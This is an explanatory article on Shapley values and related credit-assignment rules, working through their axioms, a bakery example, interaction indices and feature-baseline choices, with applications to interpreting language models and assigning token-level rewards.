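# Shapley values in AI alignment research: how they split credit and where their axioms mislead

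## What is the Shapley value, and what do its axioms require?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the people or things that produced it. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how they might share the proceeds. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. Economists use it to divide shared costs and profits, and it is now one of the better-known tools for explaining the output of machine-learning models.

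Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, often have one number for an overall result and want a number for each part that contributed to it. For example, they may want to know which words in a harmless request caused a language model to refuse it, or which of millions of training examples gave a model a bad habit. Developers may also want to reward each software agent in a team for its part in finishing a task.

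The Shapley value supplies those numbers, and a theorem shows that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions, called axioms. Papers that use the rule usually cite this theorem to justify choosing it. The strength of that justification depends on what the axioms were for.

### Players, coalitions and six orders of arrival

A player is whatever receives credit. A coalition, S, is a subset of the players. The coalition value, v(S), is the score obtained when only the players in S are present. The players and v together make up a "game" in the mathematical sense.

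In a small bakery, Ann owns the oven and makes a profit of 6 dollars a morning on her own. Ben bakes well but has no oven, and Cara has a van that can carry spare bread to a second market. Without Ann's oven, Ben and Cara earn nothing, alone or together. Ann and Ben together earn 18 dollars. Ann and Cara still earn 6, because Ann bakes no spare bread without Ben. All three together earn 30.

Ben adds 12 dollars when he joins Ann, nothing when he joins Cara, and 24 dollars when he joins both. Each figure is a marginal contribution, the change in a coalition's value when a player joins it. The Shapley value is a player's marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the players could join, and three players can join in six orders.

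| Order of arrival | Ann adds | Ben adds | Cara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Ann, Cara, Ben | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Ben, Ann, Cara | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Ben, Cara, Ann | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara, Ann, Ben | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Cara, Ben, Ann | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16 | 10 | 4 |

So Ann gets 16 dollars, Ben 10 and Cara 4. The general formula, for a set N of n players, collects the orders that give the same marginal contribution:

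$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is player i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each single player, and 1/3 for joining both others. Ann's value is then 6/3 + 18/6 + 6/6 + 30/3 = 16, as before. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra player and exceeds a million at twenty players, so most applications estimate the average from a sample.

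### Four axioms, and the till they were made for

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* reproduces Shapley's original list of three axioms. Most later writers split one of these into two to get four.

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(all players) minus v(no players). In the bakery, 16 + 10 + 4 = 30.
- Symmetry: players with the same marginal contribution to every coalition get equal credit. Two people who each hold one of the two keys to a safe get half its contents each.
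- Null player: a player who never changes any coalition value gets zero credit. A friend who only watches the others bake earns nothing.
- Additivity: the credits for the sum of two games are the sums of the credits in each game. If the bakers also run an evening stall, each one's pay for the day is the morning's pay plus the evening's.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total, which is close to bookkeeping when there is real money to share. The bakery took in 30 dollars, so shares that add up to 40 can't all be paid, and shares that add up to 25 leave five dollars unassigned. Symmetry prevents favouritism, since pay can depend only on what a person adds. The null-player axiom gives nothing to anyone who adds nothing, which protects the shares of the people who do the work.

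Under an additive rule, each baker ends up with the same total whether the group settles the morning and evening accounts separately or together, so nobody gains by arguing over the bookkeeping. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, mentions another reading. If people will play one of two equally likely games, each player's prospects are worth the average of what the two games are worth to that player. This reading is close to Shapley's own purpose, which was to assign a value to the prospect of having to play a game.

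A simple example of the axioms comes from *Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value* (2018), in which the economist Pradeep Dubey imagines people who share facilities that each have a fixed cost and a known set of users. Under one rule, each facility's users split its cost equally and nobody else pays. If three households need a road that costs 30,000 dollars and two of them also need a bridge that costs 20,000, the household that needs only the road pays 10,000 and the other two pay 20,000 each. Dubey asked high school students, fashion designers, actors, businessmen and politicians how to divide such costs in general, and reports that they invariably gave this answer. He then proved that any game can be rewritten as a list of such facilities, some with benefits instead of costs, and that the equal split always gives the Shapley value. The rule satisfies the null-player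 axiom by charging only users, symmetry by charging them equally, and additivity by settling each facility separately.

Some of this is weaker when there is no money to divide. Nobody has to pay an input feature, which is a single piece of information that a model receives, such as a person's age. *Feature Importance* (2023), which compares Shapley values with a leave-one-out method for statistical models, objects that there is no clear reason to expect the importance of features to add up to a total when the features interact. It also asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. It would mean $7.20 to a baker, but its meaning for a feature depends on what v measures, and sometimes there is no good answer. The objection is weaker when there is an actual quantity to divide, such as a single reward that a developer wants to spread over the words of a response.

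### Why only one rule passes

The proof of Shapley's theorem shows what each axiom does. It uses simple games called unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a group T of players, a coalition scores 1 if it contains every member of T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change the score, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal credit, and efficiency makes the credits add up to 1. Each member of T therefore gets 1 divided by the size of T. If the score is 12 instead of 1, each gets 12 divided by the size of T.

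Any game is a sum of unanimity games with suitable prizes. With n players there are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, one for each non-empty group. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Airiau, shows that they form a basis for the space of all games, so exactly one choice of prizes reproduces a given v. Each group's prize is its coalition value minus the prizes of all the smaller groups inside it, so the prizes are calculated from the smallest groups up. In the bakery, Ann alone has a prize of 6. Ann and Ben together earn 18, so that pair has a prize of 18 − 6 = 12. The trio has a prize of 30 − 6 − 12 = 12, and every other group has a prize of zero.

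Since the bakery is the sum of three unanimity games, additivity requires each baker's credit to be the sum of their shares in those games. Ann gets 6 + 6 + 4 = 16, Ben gets 6 + 4 = 10, and Cara gets 4. The axioms determine every step, so at most one rule can satisfy all four, and the average over joining orders does satisfy them. In any single order, the marginal contributions add up to the full result, and averaging preserves that total. The equal split within each group also removes information about interactions from the scores.

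Without additivity, the other axioms allow more than one way to split the credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), points to a rule that satisfies them by giving null players nothing and splitting the total equally among everyone else. All three bakers contribute something to some coalition, so each would get 10 dollars. Both 10, 10, 10 and 16, 10, 4 satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. Additivity is also the least intuitive axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote a standard game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". In the course slides *Fairness in Coalitional Games* (2025), Ulle Endriss finds the case for efficiency, symmetry and the dummy-player axiom (a close relative of null player)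 convincing, but adds that some may disagree with additivity.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, proved that a single condition can replace both the additivity and null-player axioms. The condition is that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's credit must be at least as large too. Only the Shapley value satisfies this condition together with efficiency and symmetry. The proof needs only the weaker condition that a player's credit depends solely on that player's own marginal contributions.

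Suppose Ann finds a regular customer who is worth 6 dollars every morning, whoever else turns up. What Ben adds to each coalition stays the same. The equal split would still raise Ben's share from 10 dollars to 12, while the Shapley value would leave it at 10 and give the whole 6 to Ann. Anyone who thinks Ben has no claim to the raise has a reason to prefer the Shapley value. That reason doesn't involve adding games together, but it still relies on efficiency and symmetry.

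Symmetry and the null-player axiom are also needed to single out the Shapley value. Without symmetry, one could fix a single order of arrival and pay Ann 6, Ben 12 and Cara 12. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a counterexample of this sort to an earlier claim that symmetry was redundant. For a function that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, the Shapley value credits each input with 1/3, while the alternative rule gives all the credit to the third input. Without the null-player axiom (or Young's condition), one could split the total equally among everyone, including the friend who only watches.

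### What the theorem takes as given

The Shapley value and its axioms take as given a list of players and a characteristic function, v, that assigns a value to every subset of them. Shapley's paper inherits from earlier game theory the assumption that games "are adequately represented by their characteristic functions". Dubey finds a more explicit version in Shapley's 1951 working paper, where Axiom I was that the value depends only on v. Two situations with the same v therefore get the same credits, however differently they work inside. If v summarizes a situation badly, the axioms provide no way to detect that.

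The bakers can measure v directly. If Cara stays at home one morning, the others can count the takings. But a trained model that takes age, income and postcode as inputs can't run on age alone, so whoever computes v({age}) has to choose what replaces the missing inputs. This replacement is called the baseline, and different baselines define different games.

The analyst also chooses the score. Kumar and colleagues list several that researchers have used with features as players: the share of variance that a linear regression explains using only the features in S, the variance of a function's output, or the model's prediction for one particular person. Each of these games has exactly one Shapley value, so two analysts can study the same model, both cite the uniqueness theorem correctly, and report different numbers because they chose different scores.

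Even what counts as a null player depends on v. One popular choice, due to Covert, Lundberg and Lee, defines v(S) as how well the target can be predicted from the features in S. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that under this choice a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the target and of every other feature. A feature that adds nothing once the others are known can still get credit if it is correlated with a useful one. The null player axiom still holds in this case, but a scientist who reads the positive score as a sign of relevance will be misled.

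The list of players matters as much. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with two features, A and B, and then add a third, C, that exactly copies B. Suppose A and B are worth nothing separately and 12 together, so each gets 6. If C also counts as a player, and v depends only on the information a coalition holds, C can stand in for B. A then completes a useful pair whenever it isn't the first to join, which happens in four of the six possible orders, so its credit rises to 8. B and C get 2 each. The total credit for the information they share falls from 6 to 4, although the model's predictions haven't changed. If B is a protected characteristic and C is a harmless-looking proxy for it, fairness audits with and without C will give different answers about how much the characteristic matters in what is effectively the same model. The theorem doesn't help decide which audit to believe.

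### Rules that give up efficiency

Much of the alignment literature compares the Shapley value with simpler rules. The simplest is the leave-one-out score, which is the drop in the full result when one player is removed, or v(all) − v(all without i). The bakery earns 30 dollars with all three players, nothing without Ann, 6 dollars without Ben and 18 without Cara, so their scores are 30, 24 and 12. These scores add up to 66 dollars, which is more than the bakery earned.

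Hart notes that paying people their marginal contribution, the amount that would be lost without them, is an old principle in economics. He adds that applying it directly fails because the payments need not add up to the total. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example from charity. A project costs 2,000 dollars and produces 15 units of benefit. Alice and Bob donate 1,000 dollars each, and the project fails without either donation. Under the leave-one-out test, each is therefore responsible for all 15 units, so their credit adds up to 30 units. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 units.

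Removing features one at a time can also give them too little credit. In the example of the copied feature, removing either B or C alone loses nothing because the other carries the same information. Both score zero, even though removing them together would lose all 12.

The leave-one-out score is the right answer to a question about a single removal. If Cara quits, Ann and Ben lose 12 dollars, and they could not learn this from Cara's Shapley value of 4. A developer who is about to delete one component from a system is in the same position. The leave-one-out score becomes misleading when someone reads it as a share of the total.

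The two rules are more closely related than they look. Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that each coalition can be given a second number, its potential, so that in every coalition the leave-one-out scores computed from potentials add up to that coalition's value v. Only one assignment does this, apart from an arbitrary added constant. In the bakery, the potential is 16 for the full trio, 12 for Ann and Ben, 6 for Ann and Cara, and 0 for Ben and Cara. Leaving out Ann, Ben and Cara in turn gives 16 − 0 = 16, 16 − 6 = 10 and 16 − 12 = 4, which are their Shapley values.

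Both rules are semivalues. *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988) describes how relaxing some of Shapley's assumptions produces families of related values, and semivalues are one such family. A semivalue is any weighted average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on coalition size. The leave-one-out score puts all the weight on the largest coalition a player can join. Putting it all on the empty coalition instead measures what each player achieves alone, which gives the bakers 6, 0 and 0. Every semivalue satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom, so by Shapley's theorem the Shapley value is the only one that also satisfies efficiency.

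The Banzhaf value is the semivalue that weights every coalition equally. Ann can join four coalitions (nobody, Ben, Cara, or both), and she adds 6, 18, 6 and 30 to them respectively. Her Banzhaf value is the average, 15. The same calculation gives Ben 9 and Cara 3.

| | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 | 30 | 15 |
| Ben | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| Cara | 4 | 12 | 3 |
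| Total | 30 | 66 | 27 |

The Banzhaf value assigns slightly less credit than the Shapley value here, but the difference between them grows with the number of players. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, and most coalitions are of middling size. With 21 players, coalitions of 8 to 12 other players carry about 74% of the Banzhaf weight and only 24% of the Shapley weight. A player who matters mainly when almost everyone else is present, or when almost nobody is, therefore gets less credit under Banzhaf.

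Scaling the Banzhaf values so that they total 30 would give Ann 16.67, Ben 10 and Cara 3.33. But the scaling factor differs from game to game, so the scaled rule is no longer additive. Someone who only wants to rank the players may not need efficiency, because the missing 3 dollars may not matter to them. All three rules rank the bakers in the same order here, though they can rank players differently in other games.

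### The games that alignment researchers set up

Alignment applications differ in all the choices the theorem leaves open. The table lists the common versions. A reward model (fourth row) is a model trained on human preferences that gives a whole response one score. Tokens are the words or word fragments that language models read and write.

| Use | Players | Coalition value v(S) | What "absent" means | Purpose of the credit |
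|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one output | Input features, or the tokens of a prompt | The model's output on that input, such as the probability of an answer | A baseline in place of the feature (a blank, an average or a random draw), or deletion of the token | Finding out what the model relied on |
| Rating features across a dataset | Input features | Predictive performance | No access to the feature when predicting | Choosing variables, checking for bias |
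| Locating a behaviour inside a network | Network parts, such as neurons or attention heads | The network's score on a task that brings out the behaviour | Zero, an average or a value from another input in place of the part's output | Picking parts to study, edit or remove |
| Turning one reward into many | Tokens or longer stretches of a response | The reward model's score for the partial response | Deletion or masking of the text | Token-level rewards for training |
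| Crediting a team | Agents | The team's reward | Removal of the agent, or a default action in place of its own | Training or ranking individual agents |
| Crediting candidate answers | Several answers to the same prompt | A score for the set, such as the reward of its best answer | A smaller set, without that answer | A separate training signal for each answer |
| Tracing behaviour to data (Data Shapley) | Training examples or data sources | Performance of a model trained on S | Training without the example or source | Explaining behaviour, keeping or dropping data, paying contributors |

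## How much about interactions is lost when each player gets one number?

A player's Shapley value adds up its shares of many group prizes without showing which groups they came from, so games that work very differently can produce identical credits.

### Two keys, three arrangements

Suppose Dana and Eli each hold a key, and the score v is the fraction of some money that the people present can reach. Together they can always reach all of it, so v(both) = 1. The keys could work in at least three ways.

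- Additive: the money is in two safes, half in each, and each key opens one of them.
- AND: there is one safe, and it opens only with both keys.
- OR: there is one safe, and the two keys are copies of each other.

In the AND game, whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 1. In the OR game, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. In the additive game, each player adds 1/2 in either order. Each player's average contribution over the two orders is 1/2 in all three games.

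| Game | What Dana reaches alone | Dana's Shapley value | Loss if Dana leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

If Shapley values give two safety filters half the credit each for blocking harmful output, a developer can't tell from those values alone whether switching one filter off would halve the protection, end it, or make no difference.

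The leave-one-out score (last column) does separate these games, but it doesn't distinguish the OR game from an empty safe, since both people score zero in both cases.

### From 1,048,575 numbers to 20

If the empty coalition scores zero, a game on n players has 2ⁿ − 1 freely chosen values, one for each non-empty coalition, as *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) sets out. The Shapley value reduces these to n credits, one per player. With three players, seven coalition values become three credits, and with twenty players, 1,048,575 coalition values become 20 credits.

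The Shapley value is a linear map because each credit is a weighted sum of coalition values. Its null space is the set of games in which every player gets zero credit. Adding one of these games to any other game changes the coalition values but not the credits. With two players, the basic example is a game that scores 1 when exactly one player is present and 0 otherwise. Adding it to the AND game gives the OR game, and adding half of it gives the additive game. With 20 players, there are 1,048,555 independent ways to change a game without changing anyone's credit.

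For any group of players, define a parity game that scores 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Every game is a weighted sum of these parity games, plus a constant. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the Shapley value in terms of the weights, and only the weights on odd-sized groups appear in it. Changing the weights on pairs, foursomes and other even-sized groups therefore has no effect on the credits. The weights on odd-sized groups do affect the credits, but the formula adds them up over all the groups a player belongs to.

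A game's score can depend heavily on which players are present even when the game is in the null space. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) gives an example with three features. The score is 1 if only the first feature is present, or if only the second and third are, and 0 otherwise. All three Shapley values are zero. But removing the first feature from the full set raises the score from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value of zero doesn't mean it is irrelevant. Similar losses underlie an impossibility theorem for feature attribution and a theorem on comparing datasets, both discussed later.

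### Giving credit to pairs

The usual repair is to give credit to groups as well as to single players. For two players i and j, the starting point is how much more they add together than separately when the members of some coalition T are already present:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

Dana and Eli have nobody else to join, so T is empty. The additive game gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0, the AND game gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the OR game gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A positive number means the players need each other, and a negative one means they can stand in for each other. The two credits and this number together determine the whole game, since a two-player game has only three free numbers.

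With more players, the pairwise Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the coalitions of other players:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

In the bakery from the previous section, Ann and Ben earn 12 dollars more together than separately when Cara is away, and 24 dollars more when she is there. Each case has a weight of 1/2, so the index for Ann and Ben is 18. The index is 6 for Ann and Cara, and also for Ben and Cara.

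The values for the three pairs add up to 30 dollars and the individual Shapley values add up to another 30, so the total is 60 dollars for a bakery that earned 30. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) object to this inflation in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* and show that it varies with the size of the interactions, so no single correction removes it.

They also find that the index can be zero when players obviously interact. In a majority vote among three players, two votes win. When the third player is absent, the other two must both vote to win, so their interaction is +1. When the third player has already voted, either of the others is enough, so their interaction is −1. The average is zero for every pair. A pairwise index is still a summary, and with 20 players it adds only 190 numbers to the original 20.

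### Why extending the axioms gives two answers

The four axioms extend to groups of players, up to a size limit the analyst sets. Efficiency then requires the credits of all these groups to add up to v(all) minus v(none). Any group that contains a null player gets zero, interchangeable players get equal treatment, and credits still add across games.

These axioms single out the Shapley value when the limit is one, but they allow more than one answer when it is two. In the bakers' case, the 12-dollar prize must then be divided among the three individuals and the three pairs. Symmetry requires the same amount x for each person and the same amount y for each pair, and efficiency requires 3x + 3y = 12. Any x meets these requirements if y = 4 − x.

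Dhamdhere and colleagues determine x and y with an extra axiom. Under their rule, the Shapley-Taylor index, groups below the size limit get no share of a larger group's prize, so x = 0 and each pair gets 4 dollars. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead uses the fact that, among credits that add up to the correct total, Shapley values minimize the weighted squared error when each coalition's value is predicted by adding up its members' credits. Applying the same criterion to credits for groups gives x = −2 and y = 6.

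| Who gets credit | Shapley value | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Ann and Ben | | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Ann and Cara | | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben and Cara | | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The bakery also shows how much predictions improve when pairs get credit. Adding up Shapley values predicts that Ben and Cara would earn 14 dollars without Ann, but they would earn nothing. Across the six coalitions of one or two bakers, these predictions are off by between 4 and 14 dollars. Shapley-Taylor is right for each baker alone and off by 4 dollars for each pair, while Faith-Shap is off by 2 dollars for all six. The squared errors add up to 672 for Shapley values, 48 for Shapley-Taylor and 24 for Faith-Shap.

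Faith-Shap fits better, but it gives Ben −2 dollars even though he never loses anyone money. The −2 only makes sense as part of a sum. Shapley-Taylor's individual credits are easier to interpret because each is what the player achieves alone, but that can also be misleading.

Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 units through poor cooperation. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody can do the task alone, and so must give each pair +0.1 to reach the correct total. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, which is much closer to the 1 and −0.1 in the example. I would use Shapley-Taylor to describe how a result builds up as players join an empty group, and Faith-Shap to predict what happens when some players are missing.

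The two rules give different credits only when there are interactions among more players than the size limit allows. If there are none, Faith-Shap reproduces every coalition value exactly, as *TT-FSI* (2026) notes, and Shapley-Taylor gives the same credits. Otherwise, Faith-Shap's credits depend on how much weight its fit gives each coalition. *Feature Importance* calls the weights behind the Shapley value non-intuitive. With 20 players, these weights make a coalition of one or 19 count about 49,000 times as much as a coalition of ten.

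### Finding interactions in a long prompt

A prompt of 100 words contains about 79 million groups of up to five words, far too many to score one by one. Kang and colleagues report that earlier interaction methods could handle only around 20 inputs. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few groups matter and that most of these are small.

SPEX masks many subsets of the words and records the model's output each time. It chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover messages sent over a noisy line. Each important group of words produces its own pattern of rises and falls in the output across the masked prompts, and a standard decoding algorithm recovers the group's members from that pattern. This took about 16,000 model calls for the shortest inputs and 43,000 for the longest.

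Kang and colleagues then tested how well each method's scores predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input. They measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The players were words in movie reviews and in DROP, a set of passages with questions that require counting or arithmetic. They were sentences in HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia articles.

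| Input | Shapley | Banzhaf | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Movie reviews, 64–127 words | −1.17 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Movie reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Shapley values score very poorly in the table, but the test puts them at a disadvantage. Random masks hide about half the words, while the Shapley value's weights favour coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. Kang and colleagues call the result unsurprising because Shapley values only have to add up to the full output.

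The Banzhaf column better shows how much one number per player can capture, because exact Banzhaf values give the best additive fit when every mask counts equally. On the longest movie reviews, they account for 59% of the variation in the model's output. For comparison, the best additive fit to the two-key AND game accounts for 67%. SPEX explains some of the remaining variation, but it also leaves a good deal unexplained on long inputs.

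An example from the same work shows what an interaction can add to an explanation. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. The small model Llama 3.2 3B correctly answered that one should not pull the lever in only 11.8% of 1,000 runs. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the prompt's last sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched, and found an interaction among the words "you haven't yet". Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This tests the explanation without relying on R², though on only one prompt.

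Tens of thousands of calls per prompt is a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number by a factor of about ten. It uses the fact that when a large group of words matters, smaller groups inside it usually matter too. For the strongest interactions examined, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one word were also among the strongest.

Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning this kind of structure. They are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. ProxySPEX trains such trees to predict how the language model responds to random masks, then calculates the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy.

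Across four datasets with 60 to 512 inputs per example, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a regression method that gives each input a single weight. Butler and colleagues compared it with LASSO because Shapley scores had done much worse in the SPEX experiments, so the gain is over a strong additive method. They warn that ProxySPEX's trees do poorly when interactions among many inputs occur without interactions among fewer of those inputs, and that people find lists of interactions harder to read than one score per word.

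ProxySPEX also computes the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which calculates exact interactions from the trees and can then correct them by estimating the interactions in the difference between the model's output and the trees' output. On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude, and it worked with more than 1,000 inputs.

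The correction doesn't always help. Thies and colleagues recommend it for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of players and k is the size of the largest group to be scored. For groups of three among 1,000 words, that means far more than a million model calls. For long prompts, users therefore mostly have to rely on the trees' uncorrected estimates.

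### When one number per player is enough

If players don't interact, giving each one a single number loses no information. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) shows that such a game splits exactly into a separate game for each player. Each player's Shapley value, Banzhaf value and leave-one-out score then equal what that player achieves alone.

We can check for interactions by comparing what each player achieves alone with the loss when that player leaves the full coalition, which takes only 42 coalition values for 20 players. Any difference between the two means there are interactions. There could still be interactions in mid-sized coalitions even if the two agree, and measuring R² on random coalitions would help find them.

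Interactions also do no harm when the analyst already knows them. In Dubey's example of households that share a road and a bridge, everyone knows who uses each facility, so anyone can work out what would happen if a household left. If Dana and Eli know that their safe needs both keys, a credit of 1/2 each won't mislead them. An analyst who knows that two parts work only together can treat them as one player.

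Some tasks need only a short list of important players. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for math problems. Attention heads are small components that move information between tokens. The paper's method ignores interactions, but switching off the top five heads it found damaged math performance about as much as switching off the five that ProxySPEX chose. It used 300 evaluations to search all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX used 500 to search only 96. However, the comparison did not test ProxySPEX at its best, because its developers had used 5,000 evaluations in similar experiments.

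Butler and colleagues had the harder task of removing many of the 96 heads in a block of three layers of a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while keeping the model's accuracy on history questions. At every level of pruning they tried, the model was more accurate with the heads ProxySPEX chose to keep than with those LASSO chose. One plausible reason is that some heads can substitute for each other, like the keys in the OR game, and a separate score for each head can't express that.

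## What does a feature's score measure when the other features are "absent"?

The last section gave the coalition values for each game. For a trained model, the analyst first has to choose a baseline to stand in for the absent features. This choice affects how much credit each feature gets and can determine whether two features seem to interact.

### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes three common choices. In each of them, the present features keep their values from x, the input whose prediction needs explaining.

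- Fixed reference: the absent features take their values from one chosen input, r.
- Independent draws: the absent features take their values from a random row of the data, whatever the present features are. The coalition value is the average prediction over many such rows. Papers call the resulting scores marginal or interventional Shapley values.
- Conditional draws: the absent features take their values only from rows that match x on the present features. The coalition value is again an average prediction.

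If f is the model, X is a random row of data and S̄ is the set of absent features, the three coalition values are:

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Suppose a loan model takes an applicant's age and years of work experience, and only the age, 19, is present. Drawing experience independently of age will sometimes give this applicant 30 years of it. Conditional draws use only values found among 19-year-olds in the data.

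A fixed reference is the easiest to compute, but the credits depend heavily on which reference the analyst picks. Suppose a model predicts a bill by multiplying price by quantity, and a customer buys one item for 10 dollars. If the reference is zero items at zero dollars, the game is an AND game, because the predicted bill stays at zero until both features are present, and each feature gets 5 dollars of credit. If the reference is one item at 1 dollar, the features don't interact, so price gets 9 dollars and quantity gets nothing.

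*The many Shapley values for model explanation* proves a uniqueness theorem for the fixed reference. The usual four axioms aren't enough because features can take a range of values, so the theorem adds two more. The first requires that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't affect the credits. The second requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature doesn't lower its credit.

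If proportionality replaces this last condition, the conditions single out a different rule, integrated gradients, which moves all the features gradually from the reference to the input and adds up each one's effect along the way. For the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with a reference of zero and an input of (5, 1), the Shapley credits are 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.

Neither theorem helps with choosing the reference. According to the same paper, this freedom has some advantage. For example, if a bank turns down an applicant, the analyst can set the reference's age to the applicant's own, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change.

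### A feature the model never reads

Suppose a model takes two features and outputs the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₁ is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, and x₂ always equals x₁. The average prediction is 0, and we want to explain the prediction for (1, 1).

| Present features | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
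| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The two methods differ only when x₂ is present alone. Independent draws fill in x₁ at random, so the average prediction stays at 0. Conditional draws use only rows where x₂ is 1, and in those rows x₁ is also 1. The conditional game is therefore the OR game from the last section, in which two people hold copies of the same key, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

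*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses a close variant of this example. As in the earlier case of correlated features, the null-player axiom still holds for v, because x₂ raises the score when it joins first and so is not a null player in v. However, people who cite the axiom usually want a guarantee about the model f. The four axioms hold for v under both methods, but the corresponding guarantees about f are weaker.

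| Guarantee about the model f | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction | Yes | Yes |
| An input that f ignores gets zero | Yes | No |
| Two inputs that f treats alike get equal credit when their values are equal | Only if they have the same distribution | Only if they have the same distribution |
| Credits for a sum of models are the sums of the credits | Yes | Yes, if the list of players stays the same |

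The third row is less of a problem than it looks. Suppose f adds two unrelated features that can each be 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. For the input (2, 2), their credits are 0.1 and 0.9. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* counts this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the credits explain a departure from the average, so a feature further from its average should get more credit. That seems right when the question is why the output differs from its average.

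The same two papers are also relevant to the last row. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* reports that conditional scores for two decision trees don't add up to the scores for their combination. But its worked example counts a feature as a player only in the functions that use it. If both features are players in every function, the scores do add up, but features then get some credit even in functions that don't use them.

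### Explaining the model or explaining the data

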